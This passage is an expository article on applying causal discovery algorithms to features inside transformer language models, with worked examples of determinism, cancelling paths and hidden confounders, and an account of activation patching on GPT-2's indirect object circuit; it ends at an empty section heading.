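# Can causal discovery algorithms recover the structure linking features inside a neural network?

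## Features, causal graphs and what there is to recover

Causal discovery algorithms take measurements of many variables and infer a causal graph, which shows which variables act on which others. Researchers have used them to trace signalling among proteins in single cells and links among currency, stock and bond markets (Ni, 2026, *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a younger field, try to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Anyone who has a network's weights can run it on millions of sentences and record its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Could a causal discovery algorithm find which features inside the network drive which others from those recordings alone?

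### Transformers and their features

The networks are mostly transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. At every token position it then maintains a running vector, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is the source of this description. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its output back. The attention half of a layer has several heads running in parallel, each of which moves information into the current token's stream from the streams of that token and earlier ones. The other half, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into scores for every possible next token.

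Since layers only add to the stream, the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's original vector and every layer's output so far. An output stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative, so layer 20 can respond directly to something layer 3 produced.

A feature is a direction or a single unit in these activations that a researcher treats as one variable. Many neurons, the obvious choice of unit, respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) assumes that each concept has its own direction and that an activation is approximately a sparse linear combination of these directions plus noise.

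A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns those directions from recorded activations. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, who trained a set of SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 language models, use the standard pair of equations, an encoder and a decoder. For an activation vector x:

f(x) = σ(E x + b)

x̂ = D f(x) + c

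Here f(x) holds one number per feature and is far longer than x. Each row of the encoder matrix E measures how strongly x points in some direction, b and c are learned offsets, and σ sets weak responses to zero. The decoder rebuilds x as a weighted sum of the columns of D, which are the feature directions. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀, the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty of λ for each active feature, so that each activation is rebuilt from few features. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, with between about 16,400 and about a million features each and over 30 million in total.

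These variables are themselves estimates, which complicates causal discovery. He and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 features on the same model and found the larger ones less stable on attention layers. They suspect splitting, where one feature breaks into several finer ones, and absorption, where a specific feature takes over part of a general one's activity. A graph of features therefore depends on the dictionary used. The rebuilt vector is also never exact, and the remainder x − x̂ passes to later layers without appearing among the recorded variables. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, call SAEs correlational, and the training objective supports this because it doesn't depend on what the network later does with a feature. Single neurons leave no remainder, since they are part of the network itself. Arora, Wu and colleagues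 (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found MLP neurons to be as sparse a feature basis as SAEs, so neurons remain serious candidates for the variables in a causal graph.

### The vocabulary of causal graphs

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, set out the standard framework, the structural causal model. Every variable X gets its value from an equation

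X := f(parents of X, U)

in which the parents are the direct causes of X and U is a noise term that stands for whatever the model leaves out. Arrows from parents to children make up the causal graph. If no sequence of arrows leads back to its starting point, the graph is a directed acyclic graph (DAG).

An intervention, written do(X := x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the causal graph, this deletes every arrow into X. Observing that X equals x is different because it gives information about the causes of X. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate this with two genes that correlate equally well with a trait. Gene A causes the trait, but gene B only shares a cause with it, so knocking out gene B doesn't change the trait. In a neural network, an intervention means setting an activation to a chosen value and running the rest of the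 computation.

Observational data provide evidence about the graph because of the causal Markov condition, under which each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. The condition holds when the graph is acyclic and the noise terms are independent of one another. A hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that influences two or more recorded ones, makes their noise terms dependent, which can violate the condition.

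A graphical rule called d-separation converts a graph into a list of independences. In a chain, X → Y → W, conditioning on Y makes X and W independent. Suppose a feature for French text drives a feature for French place names, which drives a feature that raises the score of "Paris". The first and third features correlate, but once the value of the place-name feature is known, the French-text feature gives no further information about the third. Conditioning on the middle variable has the same effect in a fork, X ← Y → W. In a collider, X → Y ← W, X and W are independent, but conditioning on Y or any descendant of Y makes them dependent. For example, if a feature fires exactly when a text is in French or about wine, and it fires on an English text, then that text must be about wine. Conditioning on a set of variables blocks a longer path if it blocks any triple along that path, and the set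 d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them.

Causal discovery reverses this inference, going from independences in the data to missing arrows. This requires faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. Effects that cancel each other violate this assumption. Suppose X affects W directly with strength β, and also through Y, with strength α from X to Y and γ from Y to W. The total effect is β + αγ. If that sum is zero, X and W look unrelated although two causal paths connect them. There is some reason to expect near-cancellation in transformers, because Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain neurons and heads free up room in the residual stream by reading information and writing out its negative.

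Even unlimited faithful data can leave the direction of some arrows undetermined. The chain X → Y → W, the reversed chain and the fork X ← Y → W all imply only that X and W are independent given Y, so no independence test can distinguish them. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent. Two DAGs are Markov equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same colliders among those whose two causes are not joined by an arrow. Equivalent graphs can still imply different effects of changing a variable. In Ni's linear example, the chain has Y = bX + noise and W = cY + noise, so raising X by one unit raises W by bc. Under the fork or the reversed chain, raising X does not change W, yet with Gaussian noise all three graphs can generate identical data.

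### How the algorithms work

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts with a connection between every pair of variables. It tests whether each pair becomes independent after conditioning on subsets of their neighbours, starting with the empty set and moving to larger ones, and deletes the connection as soon as it finds such a subset. It then identifies the colliders and infers any further directions that follow from them. The output is a partly directed graph that represents a Markov equivalence class. PC assumes faithfulness and no hidden confounders.

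FCI, short for fast causal inference, allows for hidden confounders. According to *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026), it uses the same independence test as PC with a larger set of orientation rules, and it marks each end of a connection with a tail, an arrowhead or a circle. An arrowhead at B on the connection between A and B means B does not cause A. Arrowheads at both ends indicate a hidden common cause, and a circle means the data don't determine whether that end should be a tail or an arrowhead.

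Greedy equivalence search (GES) replaces the tests with a score, commonly the log-likelihood of the data under a graph minus a penalty that grows with the number of parameters. Scoring every graph is infeasible because the number of graphs grows so quickly with the number of variables. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen count 29,281 DAGs for five variables and more than 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten. GES instead moves step by step among equivalence classes, first adding connections while the score improves, then removing connections while that improves it further.

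NOTEARS turns the search into continuous optimisation. It fits every variable as a weighted sum of the others, with the weights in a matrix B, and minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights, subject to the constraint

tr exp(B ∘ B) − p = 0

where B ∘ B squares each entry of B, tr adds up the diagonal and p is the number of variables. The exponential expands into powers of B ∘ B, and the diagonal of the m-th power adds up the weights of all round trips of m steps. Squaring keeps those weights from being negative, so round trips cannot cancel, and the expression is zero only when the graph has none. DAGMA uses −log det(sI − B ∘ B) + p log s, with s a sufficiently large constant, which adds up the same round trips with different weights. As Ni points out, the reformulation changes the computation only. Whether the data identify the graph still depends on the statistical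 model.

Yi, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, tested twelve algorithms, including PC, GES, NOTEARS and DAGMA, on more than 2,400 synthetic datasets under eight kinds of broken assumption. None of the twelve accounts for hidden confounders. The continuous methods still did well on structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of edge additions, deletions and reversals needed to turn the estimated graph into the true one. Rescaling the variables was the exception, which is a problem here because SAE features have no natural scale. Doubling a feature's activations and halving its column of D leaves x̂ unchanged. Lieberum and colleagues fix the scale by convention, keeping every column at unit length during training.

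### Three graphs that are easy to confuse

A network's wiring, or computation graph, is the set of operations it performs and the order in which it performs them. Mueller and colleagues treat this graph as the full causal graph from input to output. The program that runs the network specifies the graph completely, so nobody has to discover it. But the graph explains very little, because in a transformer almost every unit has some route to almost every later one.

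Causal discovery aims to recover which features depend on which others when the network runs. An edge from feature A to feature B means that setting A to a different value, while holding the other recorded features fixed, would change B on some of the inputs under study. The network's wiring allows a vast number of such edges, but the weights and the inputs determine which ones have an appreciable effect.

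Relations among concepts in the text form a separate graph. For example, writers put "Eiffel" and "Tower" side by side. If a feature in layer 2 fires on the token "Eiffel", and the firing of a feature in layer 6 depends only on the token "Tower", then in any ordinary corpus the "Eiffel" feature will predict the "Tower" feature one position later. The order of the layers permits an edge between them, but changing the "Eiffel" feature would do nothing to the "Tower" feature. An algorithm can avoid this false edge only if its variables include something that accounts for the shared text, such as the input tokens. Text also limits what recordings can reveal, because natural prompts show a network's response only along the variation they contain, as *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) observes.

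### Which edges are possible

In a neural network, the order of computation gives the direction of each connection, which a biologist running PC on protein measurements would also have to infer. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) use this order in CircuitLasso, which estimates connections by sparse regression. They fix at zero every block of the weight matrix that represents connections running backwards or within one location. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) similarly requires every parent to lie in a strictly earlier layer than its child. These constraints prevent cycles and remove much of the ambiguity caused by Markov equivalence. For example, if features in layers 3, 8 and 15 show the independence pattern of a chain, the fork and the reversed chain are ruled out because both need an arrow from layer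 8 back to layer 3. Attention also cannot use later tokens, so no arrow can run from a later token to an earlier one.

Two features read from the same point in the same layer have no direct edge within one forward pass, the single sweep from input tokens to next-token scores. At one token position, the encoder computes both from the same vector x using separate rows, and neither feature is an input to the other. Information moves between positions only through attention, and a layer's attention heads read the streams as the previous layer left them, so whatever layer 7 adds to the stream at the fifth token can reach the ninth token no earlier than layer 8. When two layer-7 features rise and fall together, they therefore share a cause in earlier layers or in the text, and the correct structure is a fork.

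The attention output and the MLP output of one layer count as separate points. In the usual sequential arrangement, the MLP takes the attention output as part of its input, so an attention feature can drive an MLP feature in the same layer. Overlapping directions can also make an edge appear where there is none. A dictionary with more directions than x has dimensions cannot keep them all perpendicular, so adding a multiple of feature A's column to x also shifts the encoder's value for feature B. This shift comes from how the dictionary measures x, not from any computation in the network.

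Whether edges can skip layers depends on where the features come from. Lieberum and colleagues note that the residual stream is the bottleneck through which earlier layers affect later ones. The complete streams after layer 5, taken at all positions, therefore determine everything that follows, so a graph that includes them needs no edge from layer 3 to layer 8. SAE features capture those streams only in part. The remainder, x − x̂, carries influence past the recorded layer, which can appear as a skipping edge in a graph of the features. Skipping edges are expected for features taken from MLP outputs, because each output stays in the stream for any later layer to use.

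Generated text is the exception to the rule about layers. When a language model writes, it uses its final scores to pick a token, which joins the input for the next pass. A feature in layer 20 can therefore affect another feature in layer 20, or one in layer 2, at the next position. If each feature has a separate variable at each position, the graph stays acyclic because the arrows run forward through the text. If a researcher pools the positions and keeps one variable per feature, loops can appear, and PC, GES, NOTEARS and DAGMA all assume there are none.

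### Why infer what one could test

Researchers with full access to a neural network can run any experiment on it, which they can't do with a cell or an economy. To learn whether feature A affects feature B, they can change A and observe B. Activation patching does this by swapping in an activation from another input. The argument for using recordings alone is that they require less compute. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and the smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries for its residual stream hold 16,384 features per layer. That makes 268 million candidate edges between any two layers and about 87 billion over all pairs of layers, even without distinguishing token positions. Yin and colleagues argue that one intervention per candidate edge would take a prohibitive amount of compute at this scale. Gradient-based approximations reduce the compute per estimate but still need forward and backward passes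 through the model. CircuitLasso needs one forward pass per input to record the activations, then runs regressions on the stored values.

The number of edges somewhat overstates how many runs are needed. After a single intervention on A, a researcher can read off every later feature at once, so the number of runs can grow with the number of features instead of the number of pairs. But such a run measures the total effect of A along all paths. Separating a direct edge from the indirect routes requires holding the intermediate features fixed, which multiplies the number of runs. According to Yin and colleagues' analysis, the work of regression for two layers also grows with the square of the dictionary size. Regression saves computation by replacing passes through the network with arithmetic on stored activations.

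Yin and colleagues describe their linear model as a surrogate for the network's computation, and they do not justify the resulting graph by appealing to the theorems under which causal discovery recovers a true graph. Those theorems typically assume independent noise, but a language model's activations are deterministic, so with the input fixed, the network's structural equations contain no noise term U. Yin and colleagues therefore interpret the residual in their regression as linearisation error.

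## A three-feature network worked by hand

Noise lets causal discovery algorithms distinguish a cause from a copy of that cause. The small examples below show why, and also show the problems caused by cancelling effects and unrecorded variables. In each, the variables are features, the arrows run from earlier layers to later ones, and the random terms represent variation in the text that the network processes. The equations fix the true graph, so readers can check PC's output edge by edge.

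### A feature copied without change

Let x and w be independent standard normal variables, and let

h = x

y = h + w

The true graph is x → h → y, where h is a copy of x, and w stands for everything else that feeds into y. Transformers routinely copy features this way. If no layer between two depths writes along a given direction of the residual stream, the stream's component in that direction is the same at both depths.

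PC starts with all three connections and tests each pair without conditioning on anything. The variables x and h correlate perfectly, and y correlates with each of them at 1/√2, about 0.71, so PC keeps every connection. It then conditions on one variable at a time. Given h, x is a constant, and a constant is independent of everything, so PC correctly deletes x–y. But given x, h is also a constant, so PC deletes h–y too, which is a real edge. It keeps x–h after conditioning on y. PC therefore returns a line between x and h and leaves y isolated, even though the first round of tests found that y correlates with both. Neither a larger sample nor a different test order helps.

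An experimenter recovers the chain in three runs. Raising x by 1 raises both h and y by 1. Raising h alone by 1 raises y by 1 and leaves x unchanged. Raising x while holding h at its old value leaves y unchanged, so x acts on y only through h.

*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) uses the same kind of chain to show that PC is unsound when one variable determines another. A better search would not help, because no DAG has d-separations that match the independences in the data. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a vector X, its mean Y, and a noisy effect of the mean, Z. X and Z are independent given Y, and Y and Z are independent given X, yet Z depends on the pair (X, Y). No DAG can represent this combination, because d-separation obeys the intersection axiom: if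 Y separates X from Z, and X separates Y from Z, then Z must be separate from both with no conditioning at all.

A little noise restores faithfulness, at a price in samples. Let h = x + 0.01e, where e is another independent standard normal variable. The partial correlation of h and y given x is the correlation between what remains of each after subtracting x, which is 0.01e for h and 0.01e + w for y:

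0.0001 / (0.01 × √1.0001) ≈ 0.01

With n samples, the standard test at the 5% level has an even chance of detecting a small partial correlation r when r√n is about 1.96. Here that takes (1.96 / 0.01)², or about 38,000 samples, and an 80% chance takes about 78,000. With much less data, PC will usually isolate y just as before. The number of samples needed for an even chance grows with the inverse square of the noise, so a standard deviation of 0.001 requires about 3.8 million. Researchers can record millions of tokens from a language model, so they can overcome near-copying with more data, but not exact copying.

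### Effects that cancel

In the second example, x reaches y along a skip path with weight +1 and through a middle feature m with weight −1:

m = x + e

y = x − m + w

Again e and w are independent standard normals. Substituting the first equation into the second gives y = w − e, which doesn't contain x, so x and y are uncorrelated. PC deletes x–y in its first round. It keeps x–m (correlation 0.71) and m–y (correlation −0.5). Because PC separated x from y without conditioning on m, it marks m as a collider and returns x → m ← y. This graph omits the skip path from x to y and reverses the arrow between m and y.

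*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) gives a medical version of this example. Birth control pills can affect the risk of thrombosis directly, and they also prevent pregnancy, which is a cause of thrombosis. If the two effects are equal and opposite, taking the pill and having thrombosis are uncorrelated. Independence tests cannot detect this kind of violation, because the collider graph accounts for every independence in the data.

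Intervening on x alone gives the same false impression. Raising x by 1 raises m by 1, and y changes by 1 − 1 = 0. The links to y appear only when the experimenter raises m alone by 1, which lowers y by 1, or raises x by 1 while holding m fixed, which raises y by 1. Real models are more complicated because some attention heads take over when an experimenter ablates another.

If the weights of a linear Gaussian model are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, exact cancellation has probability zero, but Marx and colleagues note that near-violations of faithfulness are surprisingly common in finite samples. In this network, changing the weight on m from −1 to −0.95 gives x and y a correlation of 0.036, and PC needs about 2,900 samples for an even chance of detecting it. Training also doesn't draw weights at random. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some neurons and heads erase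 information from the residual stream, and if this helps the network, training will push some weights towards cancellation.

Two causes can also each look independent of their effect even when no weights cancel. Let a and b be independent features, each active on a random half of inputs, and let y be active when exactly one of them is (exclusive or, XOR). Whether or not a is active, y is active half the time, so a and y are independent. The same holds for b and y, so PC returns a graph with no edges. Marx and colleagues use a noisy version that flips y with probability p < 1/2. The dependence then shows up only when all three variables are considered together. All three are active on p/4 of inputs, whereas full independence would give 1/8.

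Switching a on or off flips y on every input, but the average of y is one half whether a is forced on or off. The experimenter therefore has to compare outputs input by input to see the effect.

### An unrecorded cause

Suppose a feature f in an early layer and a feature g in a later one both depend on a variable u that nobody records:

f = u + e₁

g = u + e₂

All three terms on the right are independent and have variance 1. Each feature then has variance 2, their covariance is 1, and their correlation is 0.5. No recorded variable accounts for this correlation because u, which could be SAE reconstruction error, is missing. PC therefore keeps the edge between f and g, and the order of the layers directs it as f → g. A regression of g on f has a slope of 0.5, so if the edge were causal, raising f by 1 would raise g by 0.5. But ablating f leaves g unchanged. More data makes the false edge look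 more certain, and the test already has an even chance of detecting it with about 16 samples.

FCI allows for hidden confounders. Given only f, g and the order of the layers, it puts an arrowhead at g and leaves a circle at f, meaning that either f causes g or the two share a hidden cause. A third variable can distinguish these cases. Suppose e₁ is a recorded feature, a. It is uncorrelated with g, but their partial correlation given f is −0.58, so f is a collider between them. FCI therefore puts an arrowhead at f, which means that f does not cause g. Since g is in a later layer and cannot cause f, the two must share a hidden cause.

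This argument works only if some feature drives f and has no other relation to g. Such features may be rare in language models, where topic, grammar and neighbouring words make many features correlate. FCI also assumes faithfulness, so a copied feature causes much the same errors in FCI as in PC.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables*, object that FCI's output contains too little information about the hidden variables. They instead use the rank of covariance matrices. If four features each equal u plus their own noise, the covariances between the first two and the last two form a 2 × 2 matrix of ones. This matrix has rank 1, which implies that a single variable separates the two pairs, although no recorded variable does. The method assumes linear relations and requires each hidden variable to have enough children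 and other neighbours, some of which may be hidden if they have recorded descendants. With only f and g, there is no such matrix to examine. A transformer's attention and MLP layers are nonlinear, so the rank conditions would hold at best approximately.

### What the order of the layers settles

Once the order of the variables is known, one test per pair replaces PC's search. Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery*, give the rule: an earlier variable has an arrow to a later one exactly when the two remain dependent given every other variable that precedes the later one. Without the order, the number of tests PC performs can grow exponentially with the largest number of neighbours that any variable has. Applied to the four examples, with tests that detect any form of dependence, the rule gives these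 results:

| Example | True edges | PC | One test per pair, order known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied feature | x → h → y | x – h, y isolated | x → h, y isolated |
| Cancelling paths | x → m → y and x → y | x → m ← y | all three edges correct |
| XOR | a → y ← b | no edges | both edges correct |
| Unrecorded cause | none between f and g | f – g | f → g |

With cancelling paths, x and y have a partial correlation of 0.58 given m, so the skip path is kept. The unconditional test that caused PC's error is not used. The order also identifies the effect in the XOR recordings. If y is the XOR of a and b, then a is also the XOR of b and y, and Marx and colleagues show that independences alone cannot identify which of the three is the effect.

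The rule requires that there are no hidden common causes and that the joint density is strictly positive, meaning that every combination of values can occur. It does not require faithfulness. Under these conditions, each variable's parents are the unique smallest set of predecessors that screens off the rest, as long as every parent makes some difference to the variable's distribution. To see why the set is unique, suppose a variable y has two predecessors, a and b, and each one alone screens off the other. Then changing a while holding b fixed makes no difference to the distribution of y, and neither does changing b while holding a fixed. Because every combination of values can occur, changing a and then b can turn any pair of values into any other without affecting the distribution of y. So y depends on neither, and the smallest screening set is empty, which rules out a tie between {a}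 and {b}.

Determinism blocks the first step of that argument. When h = x, we never observe x = 1 with h = 2, so x never varies while h stays fixed. {x} and {h} each screen off the other variable from y, and each has one member, so the smallest screening set is no longer unique. The graphs x → h → y and h ← x → y fit the recordings equally well. They differ only in their predictions about changing h, which alters y under the first graph but not the second.

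The rule also fails when a variable is missing. If b is not recorded in the XOR example, a and y are independent under every available test, even though switching a still flips y on every input. Even when both a and b are recorded, a linear regression of y on them gives each a weight of zero, so a linear method such as CircuitLasso would miss both edges.

Whether a transformer's features have a strictly positive density depends on which activations are recorded. The residual streams after one layer determine all later activations, so recording every one of them leaves nothing random in the layers that follow. If only some features are recorded, the rest act as noise, which can break exact relationships among the recorded ones. But the unrecorded part of a stream usually feeds many later features, so the noise in one recorded feature depends on the noise in another, which is hidden confounding.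 Recording more features to remove the confounders also brings the system closer to determinism.

The test is also hard to scale. The smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B contain about 426,000 features across 26 layers. Testing one edge into the last layer means conditioning on roughly 410,000 of them, even without separate variables for each token position, and an ordinary partial correlation needs more samples than there are features to condition on.

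### Methods for deterministic systems

The recorded values of x and h are identical, which limits any fix that uses only observational data. Some fixes do work for other kinds of determinism, such as a feature that equals the sum of two others.

One of the oldest approaches, D-separation with a capital D, changes how to read independences from a graph. It treats a variable as conditioned on whenever the conditioning set determines it. Suppose h also drives a second feature, z. Fixing x fixes h, which blocks the path y ← h → z, so D-separation correctly implies that y and z are independent given x. Ordinary d-separation misses this independence. D-separation requires knowing which variables determine which others. A transformer's program provides this information, but conditioning on one complete layer then makes every pair of variables in later layers independent. Yang, Ghassami and colleagues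 (2021), in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations*, noted that nobody had established whether D-separation captures every independence. Garrabrant and colleagues report that D-separation doesn't cover their example with the vector and its mean.

Garrabrant and colleagues replace the graph with a factored space, in which every variable is a function of independent background factors. Two variables are structurally independent when they depend on separate factors, with an adjustment for any variables being conditioned on. This handles deterministic functions without contradiction, at least for variables with finitely many values. But in the copied-feature example, x and h are the same function of the same factor, so the framework provides no basis for choosing between them as the cause of y. Garrabrant and colleagues express interest in applying it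 to neural network interpretability but don't develop the idea.

Lemeire and colleagues adapted PC to deterministic data using information equivalence. Two variables are information equivalent with respect to a third if both depend on it and each screens the other off from it, as x and h do with respect to y. An algorithm that checks for this pattern can correctly conclude from the recordings that y connects to x or to h, instead of deleting both edges. The order of the layers doesn't narrow this further, since x and h both come before y. In a transformer, the equivalent sets could be large groups of features, and checking all of them would take a lot of computation.

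Yang and colleagues restrict the model instead. Each variable is a linear combination of earlier variables and independent sources. Variables may share sources, so the model allows both hidden confounders and deterministic relations. Whenever one variable directly causes another, the effect must contain at least one source that the cause lacks. A feature that sums two others can meet this condition, but h = x cannot. The method also needs data from which an algorithm can separate the sources, for example because they are not Gaussian. Finally, every source in a cause must reappear in all of that cause's descendants, which rules out complete cancellation. SAE features are not Gaussian, since they are zero on most inputs. But their relations across layers are not linear, and nothing about the text guarantees that the sources are independent.

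Information-geometric causal inference tries to identify which of two variables is the cause when the effect is an invertible function of it. In *Inferring deterministic causal relations*, Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues (2012) assume that the distribution of the cause is unrelated to the function from cause to effect. The effect's values then cluster where the function is flat, which makes it possible to tell the two directions apart. For variables between 0 and 1 with y = f(x), one version of the method averages log |f′(x)| over the data and infers that x causes y if the average is negative. If x is uniform and y = x², the average is log 2 − 1, about −0.31, so the method correctly infers that x causes y. If y = x, the average is log 1 = 0 and the method gives no answer. In a neural network, the order of the layers already determines the direction, so researchers would gain little from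 this method even where its assumption holds.

A different approach looks for the graph with the fewest edges. *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, Dai and colleagues) assumes that the true Markov equivalence class is the unique sparsest one that satisfies the Markov condition, a weaker assumption than faithfulness. It builds on *Reliable Causal Discovery with Improved Exact Search and Weaker Assumptions* (Ng, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), which made exact search practical for linear Gaussian data with hundreds of variables. Suppose v₃ = v₁ + v₂ and y = v₃ + w. The pair v₁ and v₂ screens off v₃ from y, and v₃ screens off the pair from y, but drawing one arrow to y from v₃ takes fewer edges than drawing two from v₁ and v₂, so the search finds the right graph.

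If y takes v₁ and v₂ directly as inputs and adds them, the same preference leads the search to draw one arrow from v₃, which y never uses, instead of two arrows from v₁ and v₂. Copying a feature produces a tie, because x → h → y and h ← x → y have two edges each. Li and colleagues' theorem excludes both cases. It requires a variable outside a deterministic cluster to have fewer direct causes in the cluster than the cluster's size minus one. For the copied feature, y has one cause in a cluster of two, and 1 is not less than 1.

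Exact search is slow, so Li and colleagues developed DGES, which uses it on only part of the graph. DGES first finds the smallest sets of variables with a deterministic relation. It then runs a modified GES that keeps an edge when the apparent independence comes from determinism. Finally, it runs an exact search over the deterministic sets and their neighbours. Li and colleagues tried it on 3,000 US census records with five variables, including annual income and adjusted annual income, which is income multiplied by a constant. PC lost every edge between the two incomes and the other three variables. DGES kept such edges, connecting occupation to income, and sex and age to adjusted income. The data give no reason to divide the edges this way, because one income column is a rescaled copy of the other.

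DGES is poorly suited to transformers. It assumes no hidden confounders, and if the layers were fully recorded, the deterministic sets would include almost the whole network, giving the exact search far more variables than it can handle.

Weaker forms of faithfulness help with XOR and with some cancelling paths. *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang, 2012) splits the assumption into one part about which variables connect and another about the direction of the arrows, and shows that the data can test the second if the first holds. Copying violates the first part, since h and y are adjacent but independent given x. Marx and colleagues weaken the first part so that an edge can show up as a dependence between one variable and a pair of others, which is enough to detect XOR. This doesn't help with copying, because h is constant once x is fixed and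 is therefore independent of any pair.

Another option is to keep the copies together. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (Ninad, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) treats a whole vector as one variable, so near-deterministic relations among its components no longer matter. Climate scientists can use this to ask whether temperatures across one ocean affect air pressure over another. But in a transformer, treating each layer's residual stream as one variable would recover little more than the order of the layers, which researchers already know.

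### Adding interventions to the data

Changing h independently of x breaks the tie that all these methods face. *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (Lippe, Cohen and Gavves, 2021) introduced ENCO, an algorithm that learns from observational and interventional data together. It trains one small neural network per variable, on observational data only, to predict that variable from varying subsets of the others. It then samples candidate graphs and compares how well the parents in each graph predict the variables under interventions. It raises the probability of edges that improve these predictions by more than a fixed penalty and lowers the probability of the rest. The reasoning is that a variable's dependence on its true causes stays the same when someone intervenes elsewhere, while a mere correlation may change.

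Lippe and colleagues tested ENCO on ten random graphs in which every variable that had children was a deterministic function of its parents. ENCO's average SHD was 1.4, against 20.6 for SDI, an earlier method that also learns from interventions. SDI missed some true edges and added many false ones, sometimes making two variables each point to the other. Interventions were therefore not enough by themselves, and accuracy depended heavily on how the method learned from them.

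They also built a graph much like the copied feature, with three binary variables in which the second is an exact copy of the first and both drive the third. Recordings cannot separate the two causes, but setting the second variable at random makes it sometimes differ from the first, which reveals how each affects the third. ENCO recovered the graph without error.

ENCO can also detect some hidden confounders. In the example with f and g, f helps to predict g in ordinary recordings but stops helping once the experimenter sets f at random. ENCO looks for edges that improve prediction under interventions on other variables and worsen it under interventions on either of the two variables they connect. On 25 random graphs with five hidden confounders each, it found 96.8% of the confounders with no false alarms. This version covers only confounders of two variables that have no direct edge between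 them.

Lippe and colleagues' guarantee that their method converges to the true graph assumes interventions on every variable and no hidden confounders. On random graphs of 25 variables, the average SHD was 4.6 with interventions on all 25 and 28.5 with interventions on only four. Removing cycles from the output reduced these figures to 0.2 and 9.0. In a neural network, the order of the layers would rule out cycles from the start. A transformer allows interventions on every variable, but the number of features is an obstacle. Lippe and colleagues' largest graphs had 1,000 variables, and the smallest Gemma Scope dictionary for a single layer has 16 times as many.

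## Activation patching on the indirect object identification circuit

Interpretability researchers often avoid the problem of too many features by using larger components, such as attention heads, as their variables. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and 144 heads are few enough to intervene on one at a time. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used such interventions to explain one behaviour. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", the indirect object, over "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues traced this to a circuit, a subgraph of the network's components that carries out a behaviour. The model is tiny by present standards and later work has revised some of their conclusions, but researchers still test new methods on this circuit.

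The prompts came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. A token's logit is its score before the model converts scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 prompts, the logit of the indirect object exceeded that of the subject by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. Each intervention's effect is the change it causes in this logit difference.

### Three runs of the model

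Activation patching needs two prompts and three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt, x, and the experimenter stores its activations. In the corrupted run, the model processes a second prompt, x′, that lacks the information of interest, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", which keeps the grammar but repeats no name and mentions neither Mary nor John. In the patched run, the model processes one of the two prompts again, but the experimenter overwrites one activation with its stored value from the other prompt, and the model recomputes everything after that point.

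Let L be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and let C be the output of one head. The experimenter can patch in either direction:

effect of corrupting C = L(x; nothing patched) − L(x; C := C(x′))

effect of restoring C = L(x′; C := C(x)) − L(x′; nothing patched)

Corrupting C in a clean run shows how much the behaviour depends on C when the rest of the network has the right information. Restoring C in a corrupted run shows how much C's information achieves when the rest lacks it. The two results can differ completely. Suppose two heads are active on the clean prompt and inactive on the corrupted one, and the output is 1 when at least one of them is active and 0 otherwise (an OR gate). Corrupting one head leaves the output at 1, but restoring one head is enough to bring it back from 0 to 1. If the output needs both heads (an AND gate), corrupting either one changes it to 0, and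 restoring only one leaves it at 0.

The choice of corrupted prompt limits which heads the experiment can find. If x′ also repeated a name, patching would preserve the signal that some name has occurred twice, and heads that carry only that signal would look irrelevant. Wang and colleagues therefore used prompts with three unrelated names. They ablated a head by replacing its output with the average over such prompts, because setting outputs to zero gave noisy results.

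### Following paths back from the output

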